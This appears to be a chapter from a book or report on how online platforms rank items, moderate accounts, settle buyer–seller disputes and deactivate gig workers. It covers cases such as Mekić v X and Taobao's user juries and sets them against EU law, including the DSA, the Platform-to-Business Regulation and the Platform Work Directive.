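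Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, has tried a narrower form of help by adding a separate channel for new items to its search results. *Towards Sustainable Growth* (2026), a paper by the system's builders, reports that in a live experiment, sales of new items rose by 5.39% in value and total search sales by 0.31%. The builders conclude that the channel created additional sales. Whether sales of older items fell depends on new items' share of the total. If that share is 5%, the growth in new items explains nearly all of the 0.31% increase. If it is 20%, older items must have lost almost 1% of their sales.

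### Boosts by hand

Employees can also override the formula for particular items. *Forbes* reported in 2023 that TikTok staff could boost a chosen video's views, a practice known inside the company as heating, and that some had done this for their own accounts or those of people close to them. Heating may have good uses, such as helping a new creator find an audience. But viewers couldn't tell that an employee had chosen the video, and other creators couldn't know they had lost those views.

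A boost can keep affecting viewers after it ends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an experiment on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Viewers who received the boost used the app 14.75% more late at night and 2.18% more overall during the campaign week, and the increase continued for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

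Luo and colleagues think the software had been showing some of these viewers too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. In their account, the campaign revealed this taste, and the software then recommended more celebrity content. The increase is well established because the platform assigned viewers at random, but the explanation rests on patterns in what the app showed them afterwards. An employee who approves a week-long exception may therefore be changing the ranking for much longer, and switching the boost off doesn't restore the previous ranking.

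### Demotions by hand

When a Google employee finds that a website breaks the company's spam policies, for instance by buying links to itself, Google can take a "manual action", lowering some or all of the site's pages in search results or removing them. Google tells the owner through Search Console, its service for people who run websites. The owner can fix the problem and file a reconsideration request explaining the changes, and Google reviews the request.

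A site that falls because Google changed its general ranking software gets no such notice and can't request a review, even if it loses just as many visitors, because no employee made a decision about that particular site. This can seem perverse to the site's owner, since a spammer caught by an employee gets a notice and a review, while an honest owner has to guess why the site fell.

Publishers and Google also disagree about what counts as spam. One Google policy targets websites that let outside companies publish pages there to exploit the site's good ranking, such as a newspaper with a coupon section. Publishers say this is a legitimate way to pay for journalism, while Google says the pages mislead searchers and push better results down. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the policy treats publishers unfairly.

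### Mekić v X

In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch privacy researcher, posted on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's software flagged the post as possible child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. His name stopped appearing as a suggestion when other users typed it, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw them in their timelines. X didn't tell him about the restriction, and he found out from other users.

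Mekić wrote to X and received an automatic reply that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". In January 2024, after he sued, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered the restriction but broken no rule, and that X had lifted the restriction.

A paying subscriber to X represented himself in a small-claims procedure and won most of his case. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) held in its order of 5 July that X had broken its contract with him. X's terms let it withdraw features at any time and for any reason, which the court found unfair to consumers. It also held that hiding an account restricts the visibility of its content under Article 17 of the DSA, so X owed him a statement of reasons. X argued that it handles too many posts to be expected to send such messages. The judge replied that a company's size doesn't excuse it, and that the DSA demands more of large platforms.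 *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* (Golunova, 2024) reports that X had also failed to provide the contact point the law requires.

The damages were $1.87, part of his subscription fee. Leerssen (2024) calls the amount symbolic in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* and contrasts it with the €27,279 that a Belgian court awarded Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, over hidden restrictions by Meta. The Belgian court based its award on the GDPR.

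Mekić used the GDPR in a separate case. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the court ordered X to explain the automated decision, including any "reputation scores" and labels attached to his account, or pay €4,000 a day. X appealed, and in April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal confirmed that he was entitled to his data, according to NL Times.

Mekić could prove his case because anyone can check for a hidden account by typing its name and seeing whether it appears. Leerssen points out that a partial demotion in a recommendation feed is much harder to detect, so users may depend on regulators, auditors and researchers who can see the platform's data.

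The ruling also leaves most ranking changes untouched, because Article 17 covers only demotions for illegal content or breaches of the platform's terms. If X had given less weight to all posts about legislation, Mekić might have lost as many readers without any right to a statement of reasons. A platform could exploit this by turning a penalty into a signal in its ranking formula. Regulators should look at what the signal measures. If it estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, lowering the post on that basis is moderation, even if the company calls it something else.

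### What the law requires of a ranking

EU law on ordinary rankings mostly requires disclosure. Since July 2020, Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation has required marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main parameters of their rankings, why these matter more than others, and whether payment can improve a position. Unlike the GDPR, the regulation also protects limited companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus.

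Article 27 of the DSA creates a similar duty towards everyone who uses a platform's recommendations. A platform that offers several ways to order a feed must let users switch between them easily. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish procedural fairness, which concerns the rules, from distributive fairness, which concerns the outcome. The disclosure duties serve procedural fairness. A seller may learn that price, delivery time and ratings matter most, in that order, but not why she fell 27 places on a particular day. The duties also do not entitle her to any share of exposure.

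Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act comes closer to regulating the outcome. It forbids gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the Commission has designated, to favour their own products and services over similar ones from other companies in rankings. Their ranking conditions must also be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Amazon may list its own headphones first because shoppers prefer them, but not because it added points for its own brand. Telling the two cases apart requires access to the weights.

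The main precedent, which predates the Digital Markets Act, is the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping comparison service at the top of search results while its software demoted rival services. The highest-ranked rival appeared on average on page four. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. The Commission opened a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, under the Act in March 2024, and a year later reached the preliminary view that Google Search still favoured its own services.

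Google defends itself by pointing to a conflict between businesses. It said its compliance changes, which gave comparison sites more room, had cut free direct booking clicks to airlines and hotels by up to 30%. Google has an interest in that figure, but the conflict is plausible, because giving comparison sites more of the first screen leaves less for other results. Article 6(5) bars a gatekeeper from favouring its own services over those of rivals, but it doesn't settle how to divide attention between a hotel and a site that compares hotels.

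Enforcement of the DSA's rules on recommendations is at an earlier stage. In June 2025 the Commission legally bound AliExpress, a marketplace owned by Alibaba, to commitments it had offered, including some on the transparency of its recommendations. That October, an Amsterdam court granted the digital rights group Bits of Freedom preliminary relief against Meta. It ordered several significant changes to how Facebook and Instagram present their feed options, according to PYMNTS. Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed* reports that Meta announced an appeal and argued that the Commission should handle the matter rather than national courts.

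### Whether disclosure helps manipulators

Platforms object that publishing a ranking rule shows people how to cheat. If a marketplace reveals that recent sales count heavily, a seller can buy her own stock through friends' accounts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* studies how groups of listeners can coordinate to push a neglected song into more people's recommendations. Buyers and honest sellers lose when such tactics succeed.

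The Platform-to-Business Regulation doesn't require companies to publish their algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating results. The "main parameters" that companies must disclose can be a list in order of importance, without weights or thresholds.

Disclosing a ranking signal does more harm when the signal is easy to fake. A seller who learns that fast delivery matters can benefit mainly by delivering faster, which is good for buyers, while one who learns that a certain phrase in the title adds points will add the phrase. Platforms should therefore be open about how they use delivery times, returns and prices, and have a better case for keeping secret the patterns they use to detect fake reviews. A signal that sellers can exploit as soon as they hear of it is also a poor measure of quality, and the platform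 should probably replace it.

Secrecy also favours some sellers over others. A company with 50 accounts can work out much of the formula by varying titles and prices. A seller with one shop can't, so she knows less about the formula than the people secrecy is supposed to stop. Leerssen considers the risk that explanations help bad actors mostly theoretical for now, because platforms still explain so little. But he is writing about notices to users whose content a platform has restricted, and a ranking formula would be more useful to a cheat than a notice about one post.

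A marketplace could show a seller the delivery time, return rate, category and price it uses to rank her listing. This would be more useful to an honest seller than the general formula. The headphones seller, for example, would discover that the marketplace has recorded her delivery time as 12 days. A cheat would learn little from seeing her own delivery time.

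## Who decides when a buyer and a seller disagree?

A buyer says that her headphones arrived with a dead left speaker, and the seller says that they worked when he packed them. Usually neither can prove what happened to the parcel in between, so somebody has to decide whom to believe. One person gains what the other loses, whereas a ranking spreads its gains and losses over thousands of sellers.

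### From complaint to ruling

Marketplaces try to settle most of these disputes without their staff. The buyer fills in a form, picking a reason from a list, saying what she wants and attaching photographs. Software adds the order and the courier's tracking record, gives the seller a deadline and suggests a settlement, such as a partial refund. If the tracking record shows no delivery and the seller doesn't reply, the software can refund the buyer automatically. An employee sees the file only if the buyer and seller still disagree.

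eBay estimated that it handled more than 60 million cases a year, according to a 2014 article that Kwan, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, cite. Colin Rule, who used to run eBay's dispute system, has put the share that software resolved without staff at about 90%. Both figures are old, and neither shows how many buyers simply gave up.

*Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025) describes how a buyer and seller on Taobao first negotiate in the app. If that fails, a customer service employee tries to mediate, using chat histories, order details and screenshots. If the buyer and seller still can't agree, an employee or a jury of users gives a ruling. Taobao can easily enforce the ruling because Alipay, an affiliated payment service, holds the payment until the buyer confirms that she is satisfied with the goods.

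Liu reports in *You Be the Judge*, an excerpt from a book on Chinese e-commerce, that Alipay holds a buyer's payment for at most 15 days. Nobody can tell in that time whether rose seeds are genuine, and fake seeds flooded that part of the market until it collapsed.

Software can also decide a case when one side misses a deadline. In October 2025 a blogger who had sold an item for 800 yuan (about €100) on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, was on holiday abroad when the buyer asked for a refund without returning the item. The blogger didn't answer in time, so the software granted the refund, according to *闲鱼*, the Xianyu news page of the Chinese technology site DoNews. Customer service downgraded the buyer's account but said it couldn't recover the money. Two days after its first report, DoNews wrote that Xianyu would require the seller's confirmation for such refunds from the end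 of the month.

People who distrust the marketplace have few practical alternatives. The EU ran a public website for disputes between consumers and online traders, but only about 200 cases a year went through it, or 2% of the complaints submitted, according to University of London's *The end and next generation of EU single entry ODR platform* (2025). The site stopped taking complaints in March 2025. Appeals Centre Europe and similar bodies review platforms' moderation decisions, so they can't settle a dispute over broken headphones.

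### Why the marketplace is not a neutral judge

Lin quotes Taobao's terms of use, under which the platform represents neither the buyer nor the seller. But Taobao writes the rules, arranges the ruling and transfers the money. Rahman and colleagues list disputes between customers and providers as one situation in which a platform owner can use its central position to protect its own interests.

In interviews with 77 eBay sellers in France and Belgium for *Working for an Algorithm*, Curchod, Patriotta and colleagues (2019) found that sellers tended to see eBay as siding with buyers, even though sellers pay fees and buyers don't. The researchers describe an "implicit coalition" between buyers and eBay, because buyers rate the sellers and eBay uses the ratings to rank, reward and suspend them. All 77 had at least 95% positive ratings, yet many felt anxious about the next bad review. The interviews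 are good evidence of how the system feels to sellers, but weaker evidence that it treats them wrongly.

The sellers' account makes commercial sense. Suppose a marketplace earns 10% on each sale. If it wrongly refuses a €60 refund, it may drive away a buyer who spends €500 a year and lose the €50 a year it earns from her purchases. If it wrongly grants the refund, it loses at most its €6 fee, since the seller bears the rest. A seller with 2,000 good reviews on the site can't take them elsewhere, so she will probably stay.

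A site for holiday flats can instead have an incentive to side with the host, because a host who lets a flat all year brings in more fees than a guest who travels once.

### Juries of buyers and sellers

A marketplace can reduce its conflict of interest by letting users decide disputes. Alibaba set up a public jury in 2012. A former employee who designed it told Liu that the main reason was the complexity of the disputes rather than their number, and that the company wanted a fairer process. Jurors must have been members for at least a year, have a good credit record, and pass a test. They see the evidence but not the parties' names, vote without consulting each other, and earn experience points instead of money.

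Sellers complained that most jurors were buyers. To investigate, Kwan and colleagues examined every transaction dispute the jury decided between June 2016 and February 2018. These 618,329 cases drew 6.2 million votes from 155,520 jurors, 80% of them buyers. Taobao assigned cases more or less at random, so the researchers could compare how buyers and sellers voted on the same case, even though they couldn't know who deserved to win. If sellers on the jury support the seller more often than buyers do on the same evidence, at least one group is favouring its own side.

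Jurors who were sellers were 4.07 percentage points more likely to vote for the seller, or roughly 10% more likely, since about 40% of all votes went to sellers. The gap was about a third wider in close cases, defined as those where the first few votes were split. It also widened when jurors learned that the majority had ruled against their side more often than they themselves had. Showing jurors the results can therefore make them more partisan.

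Experience narrowed the gap from about 23 percentage points among jurors with none to 1.3 at the paper's median level of experience. However, that median is across votes, not jurors, and the busiest tenth of jurors cast more than 90% of the votes. The juror who cast the median vote had already voted on more than 10,000 cases. The median juror had only 141 experience points, a level at which the paper's formula implies a gap of about 14 percentage points. Some of the narrowing may have come from biased jurors quitting, but the gap also narrowed as the same jurors gained experience.

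For most of the period, the first side to get seven votes won, so a panel had at most 13 jurors. Suppose buyers on the jury support the seller 40% of the time in a particular dispute, and jurors vote independently. A panel of 13 inexperienced buyers would find for the seller about 23% of the time. A panel of 13 inexperienced sellers, each supporting the seller 63% of the time, would do so about 83% of the time. With very experienced jurors, the figures would be 23% and 26%, so it would matter little whether the panel was made up of buyers or sellers.

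Kwan and colleagues simulated Taobao's actual mix of jurors and found that bias changed no more than about 2.2% of outcomes. Most cases weren't close, and experienced jurors cast most of the votes. Raising the required majority from seven to 16 more than doubled the number of votes but reduced the effect of bias by only 5 to 17%, because the extra jurors had less experience. Doubling recruitment made the bias worse. Leaving cases to experienced jurors when the count stood at 3–2 after five votes reduced the effect by 41 to 71%.

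These results support choosing panelists for their experience, at least in close cases. They don't show that the verdicts were right, since buyers and sellers who misread the evidence in the same way would show no gap. Having equal numbers of buyers and sellers on a panel might also make sellers more willing to accept a loss, but the study didn't test that. Under the seven-vote rule, the jury decided the median case in 73 minutes, while Taobao's customer service usually took three to four days.

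Such juries still operate. Liu writes that Taobao's main site used them widely by 2020 and that Xianyu now uses them frequently. Lin says that Taobao's dispute system broadly continues, although the fieldwork dates from 2021. Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge* describes juries on Chinese food-delivery apps, where users judge late deliveries and unfair reviews. It reports more than 6 million registered jurors.

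A platform that sets up a user jury may have to follow its verdict. DoNews' *平台擅自推翻评判官裁决被判违约* (2026), a brief the site labels as machine-generated, reports a September 2026 ruling by the Beijing Internet Court on a marketplace for commemorative coins. Users had voted 7–1 for the seller of a silver coin, but the platform overrode them and gave the buyer a refund. The court held that the platform had broken its own rules and ordered it to pay the seller the price, postage and interest in return for the coin.

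China's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025) also requires marketplaces to apply their rules, including those on disputes, openly, fairly and impartially. 国家市场监督管理总局 and 国家互联网信息办公室 issued the regulation, which took effect in February 2026.

### The cracked coffee table

Jurors and employees both depend on the evidence the parties send them. In 2025 a London-based academic rented a flat in Manhattan through Airbnb for two and a half months, but left after seven weeks because she felt unsafe in the area. The host then claimed that she had caused more than £12,000 of damage, with evidence that included images of a cracked coffee table, according to Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos to claim $16K*. PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025) reports that she denied everything and said that only two people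 had visited her.

Airbnb sided with the host and asked the guest to pay £5,314, according to TechStory. She appealed, pointing out that the crack in the table looked different in two images. She believed somebody had altered them, possibly with AI. Five days after the Guardian asked about the case, Airbnb reversed its decision. It credited her with £500, then offered £854, which she refused, and finally refunded the full cost of her stay. The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) put the refund at almost £4,300 and reported that Airbnb had apologised and begun an internal review of how it handled the case.

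The guest alleged that the images were manipulated, and the news reports don't describe a forensic test that confirmed it. Still, the host needed only his images of damage to win the first decision, while the guest had to show that she hadn't damaged a flat she could no longer enter. She could challenge the images because two of them didn't match. If the host had sent only one, she would have had little evidence except her word.

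Guests can also fail to get a full refund when nobody has called their photographs fake. A family sent Airbnb pictures of squalid accommodation in a disused shopfront and got back half of what they had paid. They received a full refund only after CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, stepped in. Neither case shows how often Airbnb decides disputes wrongly.

A photograph is good evidence only while it is hard to fake. Suppose 900 of 1,000 damage claims are true, and 720 of the honest hosts send a photograph. If faking one takes skill, perhaps five of the 100 dishonest hosts manage it, and more than 99% of the claims with photographs are true. If anybody can fake one on a phone, 80 dishonest hosts might send one too, and the share falls to 90%. That is the same share as among all claims, so the reviewer learns nothing from the photograph.

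Customers forge evidence too, including documents as well as images. 星島頭條's *逼離婚代辦退款 主題公園插隊 揭秘網購平台「閑魚」 古怪服務* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper article on odd services sold on Xianyu, includes a traveller's account of paying an agent to get a refund for flights and hotels. The money arrived within days, and the traveller later found out that the agent had forged papers showing a serious illness and a death.

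Reviewers can ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as dated photographs from both check-in and check-out, the original image file, a short video recorded on request, or a repair invoice they can confirm with the repairer. But providing it also takes honest people time.

### Refund first or proof first

When a buyer complains, a marketplace can either give a refund and investigate later, if at all, or ask for proof first. Suppose 1,000 buyers report faulty goods, 900 of them honestly. If the platform asks for proof first, each buyer has to spend time worth €10 on photographs and forms, and each review costs the platform €5. Half of the honest buyers give up if the item cost €20, but only 2% do if it cost €800. Of the 100 dishonest buyers, 20 can produce convincing fake evidence and the rest don't try. Reviewers accept every claim that reaches them.

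| Item and rule | Honest buyers lose | Sellers lose to false claims | Reviews cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €20, refund first | €0 | €2,000 | €0 | €2,000 |
| €20, proof first | €13,500 | €400 | €2,350 | €16,250 |
| €800, refund first | €0 | €80,000 | €0 | €80,000 |
| €800, proof first | €23,220 | €16,000 | €4,510 | €43,730 |
| €800, proof first, all 100 dishonest buyers have fakes | €23,220 | €80,000 | €4,910 | €108,130 |

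For the €20 item, asking for proof does far more harm than the fraud it prevents. False claims would have to rise from 100 to about 800 before refunding first did as much harm. They would probably rise somewhat once people noticed that nobody checked.

For the €800 item, asking for proof is better only while fakes are rare. In the last row, it is worse than having no check at all, because honest buyers have to do the paperwork and dishonest ones still get their money. A platform that keeps asking for photographs after they stop being useful evidence burdens mainly honest people.

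The totals also count every euro the same, whoever loses it. Refunding first may be cheapest overall, but three false claims in a month can wipe out a small seller's profit. The platform would have a much stronger reason to catch buyers who claim repeatedly if it paid for small refunds itself instead of taking the money from sellers.

It seems best for platforms to refund small claims at once, except for accounts that claim unusually often, and to have people examine large claims using evidence that is hard to fake. Xianyu's old rule is hard to defend on this basis, because it settled an 800-yuan claim after one side didn't reply for a few days.

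### Suspending a seller

Complaints can also put the seller's whole account at risk. Curchod and colleagues report that eBay calculates a level for each seller every month from figures such as the percentage of transactions with defects and the percentage dispatched late. eBay temporarily suspends sellers whose detailed ratings stay below standard. One seller compared this to a sword hanging over the big sellers, because some customer will always leave a terrible review.

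Marketplaces often hold a suspended seller's balance as well, since a fraudster could otherwise withdraw the money before buyers asked for refunds. An honest seller still has to pay her suppliers. If the marketplace holds €20,000 of her money for two months, she may run out of cash before anyone reads her appeal.

Amazon often asks suspended sellers to appeal with a plan of action, in which they explain what caused the problem, what they have done about it and how they will prevent it from happening again. This works well for a seller who dispatched orders late because her warehouse flooded. But a seller who did nothing wrong has no cause to explain, and sellers have long complained that the format pushes them to confess.

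A Xianyu case from November 2026 shows that human review can cause a mistake. *男子提供上门教自行车服务被判定涉黄 闲鱼回应* (2026), a Chinese news report by 看看新闻Knews, describes a Mr Kan, who teaches people in Shanghai to ride bicycles. Xianyu removed his most popular listing for sexual content, though it had more than 170 sales in two years and only positive reviews. He appealed repeatedly, but the form accepted only one image and some text, so he took his documents to the company's headquarters in Hangzhou.

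Staff told Kan a person had made the decision. The listing's title offered home visits, and its video showed a girl cycling at night. They suggested replacing the girl with a boy. The next day Xianyu withdrew the penalty and restored the listing, but Kan says few visitors came back and suspects that the platform is limiting his exposure.

Xianyu told the outlet that its automated monitoring hadn't flagged the listing, and that a reviewer had found it on a routine patrol. It denied that the penalty was a mistake, citing its crackdown on sexual services. It also said that if it told users exactly what had triggered a ban, offenders would avoid those details. That concern is fair for coded phrases in general, but Kan needed to know which words and images had led to the penalty, and he had to travel to another city to find out.

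### The Platform-to-Business Regulation

Under Article 4 of the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation, a marketplace that restricts or suspends a business seller must send her a statement of reasons by the time the measure takes effect. If it ends its whole service to her, it must normally send the statement at least 30 days beforehand. The statement must include the specific facts and the relevant ground in the marketplace's terms. The marketplace must also let the seller clarify the facts through its internal complaint process.

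There are exceptions, such as for sellers who repeatedly break the terms, but none covers Xianyu's general worry about helping offenders. Article 4 also doesn't limit how long a marketplace may hold a seller's money.

Article 11 requires the marketplace to run a free internal complaint system. It must answer each complaint individually, in plain language and within a reasonable time. It must also publish how many complaints it receives, what they are mainly about, how long they take on average and how they end. Article 12 requires it to name at least two mediators in its terms and pay a reasonable share of their costs. Mediation is voluntary, so a marketplace that takes part in good faith can still refuse to settle. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from both articles.

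Sellers have made limited use of these rights. The European Commission's first review of the regulation, in 2023, found that many businesses didn't know about it and that platforms didn't fully comply. Competition authorities have sometimes obtained similar protections for sellers by putting pressure on platforms. In 2019, after an investigation by the German authority, Amazon agreed to give sellers reasons for suspensions and 30 days' notice of ordinary terminations.

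The Commission justifies its November 2025 proposal to repeal the regulation partly by pointing to newer laws that overlap with much of it. The DSA gives sellers a statement of reasons and a way to complain internally, but it doesn't require 30 days' notice before a marketplace ends its service. Because its duties concern illegal content and breaches of the platform's terms, a seller whom a marketplace drops for commercial reasons may get less protection.

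The proposal would keep Articles 4 and 11 in force until the end of 2032, because other EU laws refer to them, but the duty to offer mediation would end sooner. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the repeal, as they must to the rest of the Digital Omnibus. Until it takes effect, suspended sellers can rely on all three provisions.

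## What can workers do when an app withholds work or closes their account?

An app can cut off a courier's income by closing her account or by no longer offering her jobs worth taking. If her orders fall from 15 a day to five, she can't easily tell whether the cause is a bad rating, a new formula, 200 new couriers or the weather.

### How an app picks a driver

When a passenger requests a ride, the app estimates how soon each available driver nearby could arrive and offers the trip to one of them at a stated fare. If that driver declines, the app tries another. Offering the trip first to a driver who often refuses can make the passenger wait longer, even if that driver could arrive soonest. Suppose Ana is two minutes away and accepts one offer in five, while Ben is three minutes away and accepts every offer. If each refusal takes 30 seconds, the passenger waits an average of 3.2 minutes when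 the app tries Ana first, compared with three minutes when it tries Ben first.

Uber's privacy notice lists a driver's likelihood of accepting a trip among the factors the company uses to match drivers with riders, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a report on seven US ride-hailing and delivery companies. DoorDash, a food delivery app, also tries to predict which offers each courier will accept. Workers who use their freedom to refuse offers may therefore get fewer of them.

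An app could use the same predictions to set pay. Researchers at Columbia University quoted by Human Rights Watch worry that it could learn the lowest rate each worker will take and offer no more than that. Ben might then get €6 for a trip that would have earned Ana €8. Human Rights Watch presents this as a risk and did not document it happening. Uber and its main US competitor, Lyft, declined to give the organisation the full list of factors in their pay calculations, so outsiders can't easily rule it out.

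Bonuses also affect which jobs people take. A courier in Portland, Oregon, needed 250 deliveries in two months to earn a $600 sign-on bonus from DoorDash. She accepted one 60-mile round trip that paid $10, although the drive cost her $33.60 at the US tax authority's standard mileage rate. Human Rights Watch analysed 308 of her orders and found that, after mileage, she earned $14.04 an hour with the bonus and $8.50 without it, compared with Portland's minimum wage of $14.

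Customer ratings can matter even more. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, averages each shopper's last 50 ratings and offers the best-paid orders to the shoppers with the highest scores. A shopper with 48 five-star ratings and two four-star ratings averages 4.96, or 4.98 if Shipt leaves out the lowest rating, as it says it does. A shopper in Michigan said her Sunday earnings fell from their usual $200 to below $150 after she got two four-star ratings. Another shopper got one star because the store had run out of many of the items.

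These shoppers inferred the cause from the timing, and slow days can have other causes. But Shipt's rule can turn a gap of a few hundredths of a star into a large difference in pay, even though so small a gap is almost no evidence of who shops better. Instacart, another grocery app, ranked shoppers in a similar way until May 2022, when it gave everyone rated 4.7 or above the same priority, so a shopper who slipped from 5.00 to 4.96 kept the same priority.

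### Short waits for customers, long waits for workers

Suppose a district produces 60 orders an hour and each takes a courier 20 minutes. On average, 20 couriers are working at any moment. If 25 are online, each spends a fifth of her time waiting for an order, and if 40 are online, each spends half. At €7 an order, the couriers earn €420 an hour in total either way, which is €16.80 each if there are 25 of them and €10.50 each if there are 40.

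Customers get their food sooner when 40 couriers are online, because somebody is usually near the restaurant. A platform that pays only for completed orders gets this faster service without paying couriers for the extra time they spend waiting.

Workers surveyed by Human Rights Watch in Texas reported spending an average of 40% of their working hours waiting. One Instacart shopper in Houston logged more than 1,500 orders over 126 weeks. Before car expenses, she earned $25.84 per hour of shopping and delivering, but $14.89 per hour when her waiting time was included. A company could advertise the higher figure and a union could quote the lower one, and both would be accurate.

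The app also affects how evenly drivers share the available work. Sühr and colleagues proposed matching drivers with passengers so that, over time, all drivers earn a similar amount per active hour. Each match doesn't have to be fair on its own, so the software can also take passengers into account.

Say two drivers, Mara and Theo, have each been online for four hours. Mara has earned €60 and Theo €32. A €10 trip comes up three minutes from Mara and five minutes from Theo. If Mara gets it, the gap between their earnings grows to €38. If Theo gets it, the gap shrinks to €18, but the passenger waits two minutes longer. Somebody at the platform has to decide how much extra waiting is acceptable to make the gap smaller. If they would accept more than six seconds for each euro of difference, Theo gets the trip.

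*Fairness in Ranking* describes how Sühr and colleagues tested their method on records of 1,462 drivers registered with a ride-hailing platform in an Asian city. They measured inequality with the generalized entropy index, which is zero when everyone has the same income. Considering drivers and passengers together made drivers' incomes more equal and shortened passengers' waiting times, because drivers happened to end up in better positions for later requests.

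*Uber Stable* (2024), a paper on matching drivers with riders, describes the same work less favorably, as algorithms that spread increases in waiting time fairly among customers. Both descriptions can be right, because sending Theo makes this passenger wait longer but may leave Mara close to the next one. The result shows that evenness and short waits don't always conflict, but not how often they do.

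The test also used past records, so drivers couldn't react to the new rule. On a real platform, a driver who knew that the app would make up for a low hourly income could sit in a quiet suburb with the app open. The platform would have to define "active" time and would probably exclude drivers who refused too many trips, which would bring back some of the pressure to accept every trip.

### From a flag to a closed account

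The companies' policies allow deactivation for reasons ranging from violence and theft to late deliveries, frequent cancellations and low ratings. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash set a minimum rating for staying on the app. Some suspensions end when the worker completes a course.

Fraud flags can come from location data or from a check that the person using the account is its owner. Six of the seven companies compare a selfie with the worker's photograph on file. A US government laboratory found in 2019 that commercial face-matching programs wrongly rejected women and people with darker skin more often. A British union documented at least 35 Uber drivers who lost their accounts, apparently because of such errors.

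Small error rates add up when people take the check often. Suppose a driver takes one selfie on each of 250 working days, and every check has the same independent chance of failing. If the software wrongly rejects her once in 1,000 checks, she has a 22% chance of at least one failure in a year. At one in 200, the chance is 71%. One failed check is therefore weak evidence that somebody else is using the account, and a person could compare the two photographs in under a minute.

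Performance records can also be wrong. In November 2020 Shipt told a worker in Austin that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course. Screenshots showed one late delivery out of more than 60 that month. She took the course because it seemed easier than appealing. Shipt deactivated her account anyway, claiming she hadn't completed the course, and restored the account only after she had taken the course twice more. She estimated she lost hundreds of dollars.

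Amazon told Human Rights Watch that it doesn't use automated technology to terminate workers on Amazon Flex, its parcel delivery app, and that a human is always involved. A Flex driver in Houston said his standing dropped to "At-Risk" even though he had emailed the company to explain that his warehouse had run late and an address was inaccessible. Both accounts can be true, because a person can be involved in a termination that rests on a score nobody corrected earlier.

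### What the Texas survey shows

Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 ride-hailing and delivery workers in Texas between December 2022 and March 2023. Forty of them, or 31%, said a platform had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the company eventually found no wrongdoing. A third had received no explanation, and more than a third couldn't work out how to appeal.

Human Rights Watch takes the share of cleared workers as a sign of a high error rate, but says that its sample doesn't represent all platform workers. It recruited people with the help of a drivers' association, through social media and in places where workers wait, such as restaurants and airports. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, which would make deactivation look more common than it is. Workers whose accounts stayed closed no longer wait in those places, so the survey may have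 missed many of them and overstated the share whom companies cleared.

The group is also small. Even in a random sample of 40, a result of nearly half would be consistent with a true share from about 30% to 60%. Human Rights Watch couldn't verify the answers against company records, and the survey counts people rather than deactivations.

The survey can also undercount wrongful deactivations, because a worker who did nothing wrong but never found the appeal form doesn't count as cleared. It is decent evidence that wrongful deactivations happen regularly and that many workers struggle to contest them, but it can't be used as an error rate for Uber or DoorDash.

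### What the Platform Work Directive gives workers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is the most detailed legal response to these problems. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass their own laws to meet its requirements.

The Directive's rules apply to systems that "take or support" decisions with significant effects on workers, including who gets a job, what it pays and who keeps an account. A platform therefore can't avoid the rules by showing that an employee took part in the decision. Employee involvement was the central dispute in the Amsterdam cases. The rules on automated management also protect self-employed people, with one exception, so a courier doesn't have to prove first that she is an employee. The Directive also makes employment easier to prove, by presuming it where the facts show that the platform directs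 and controls the work.

| When | What the platform must do | Article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request | Explain which automated systems it uses, their main parameters and how important each one is | 9 |
| At least every two years | Evaluate how decisions taken or supported by software affect workers, with their representatives involved | 10 |
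| When it restricts, suspends or closes an account | Have a human being take the decision | 10 |
| By the date such a decision takes effect | Give written reasons | 11 |
| After any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports | Explain it without undue delay and provide a contact person who can discuss it | 11 |
| Within two weeks of a request for review | Send a precise, reasoned reply in writing | 11 |
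| If the decision infringed the worker's rights | Correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation | 11 |

Under Article 9, Shipt would have to tell a European shopper that ratings affect which orders she sees and how much they count compared with punctuality, but it wouldn't have to give her the exact formula. She could also take her ratings to another app, which marketplace sellers have no right to do, though the other app wouldn't have to give the ratings any weight.

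Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the system, with the competence, training and authority to override it. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This addresses the problem at the Polish job centres, where staff rarely corrected the software because they feared punishment. A platform that demotes a reviewer for restoring too many accounts breaks the rule. To challenge a quota of 400 cases a day, workers would have to argue that the platform has too few reviewers, because a quota is not a reprisal.

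The Directive requires a human to decide on suspensions and closures, without the exceptions for contracts or consent in Article 22 of the GDPR. But it doesn't specify how carefully that person must consider the case. Its requirements of competence and authority appear in a separate paragraph about staff who oversee and evaluate the system, so a platform could argue that they don't apply to the person who confirms a closure. A court that has already dismissed symbolic reviews would probably reject this argument, but national laws could settle the point in advance.

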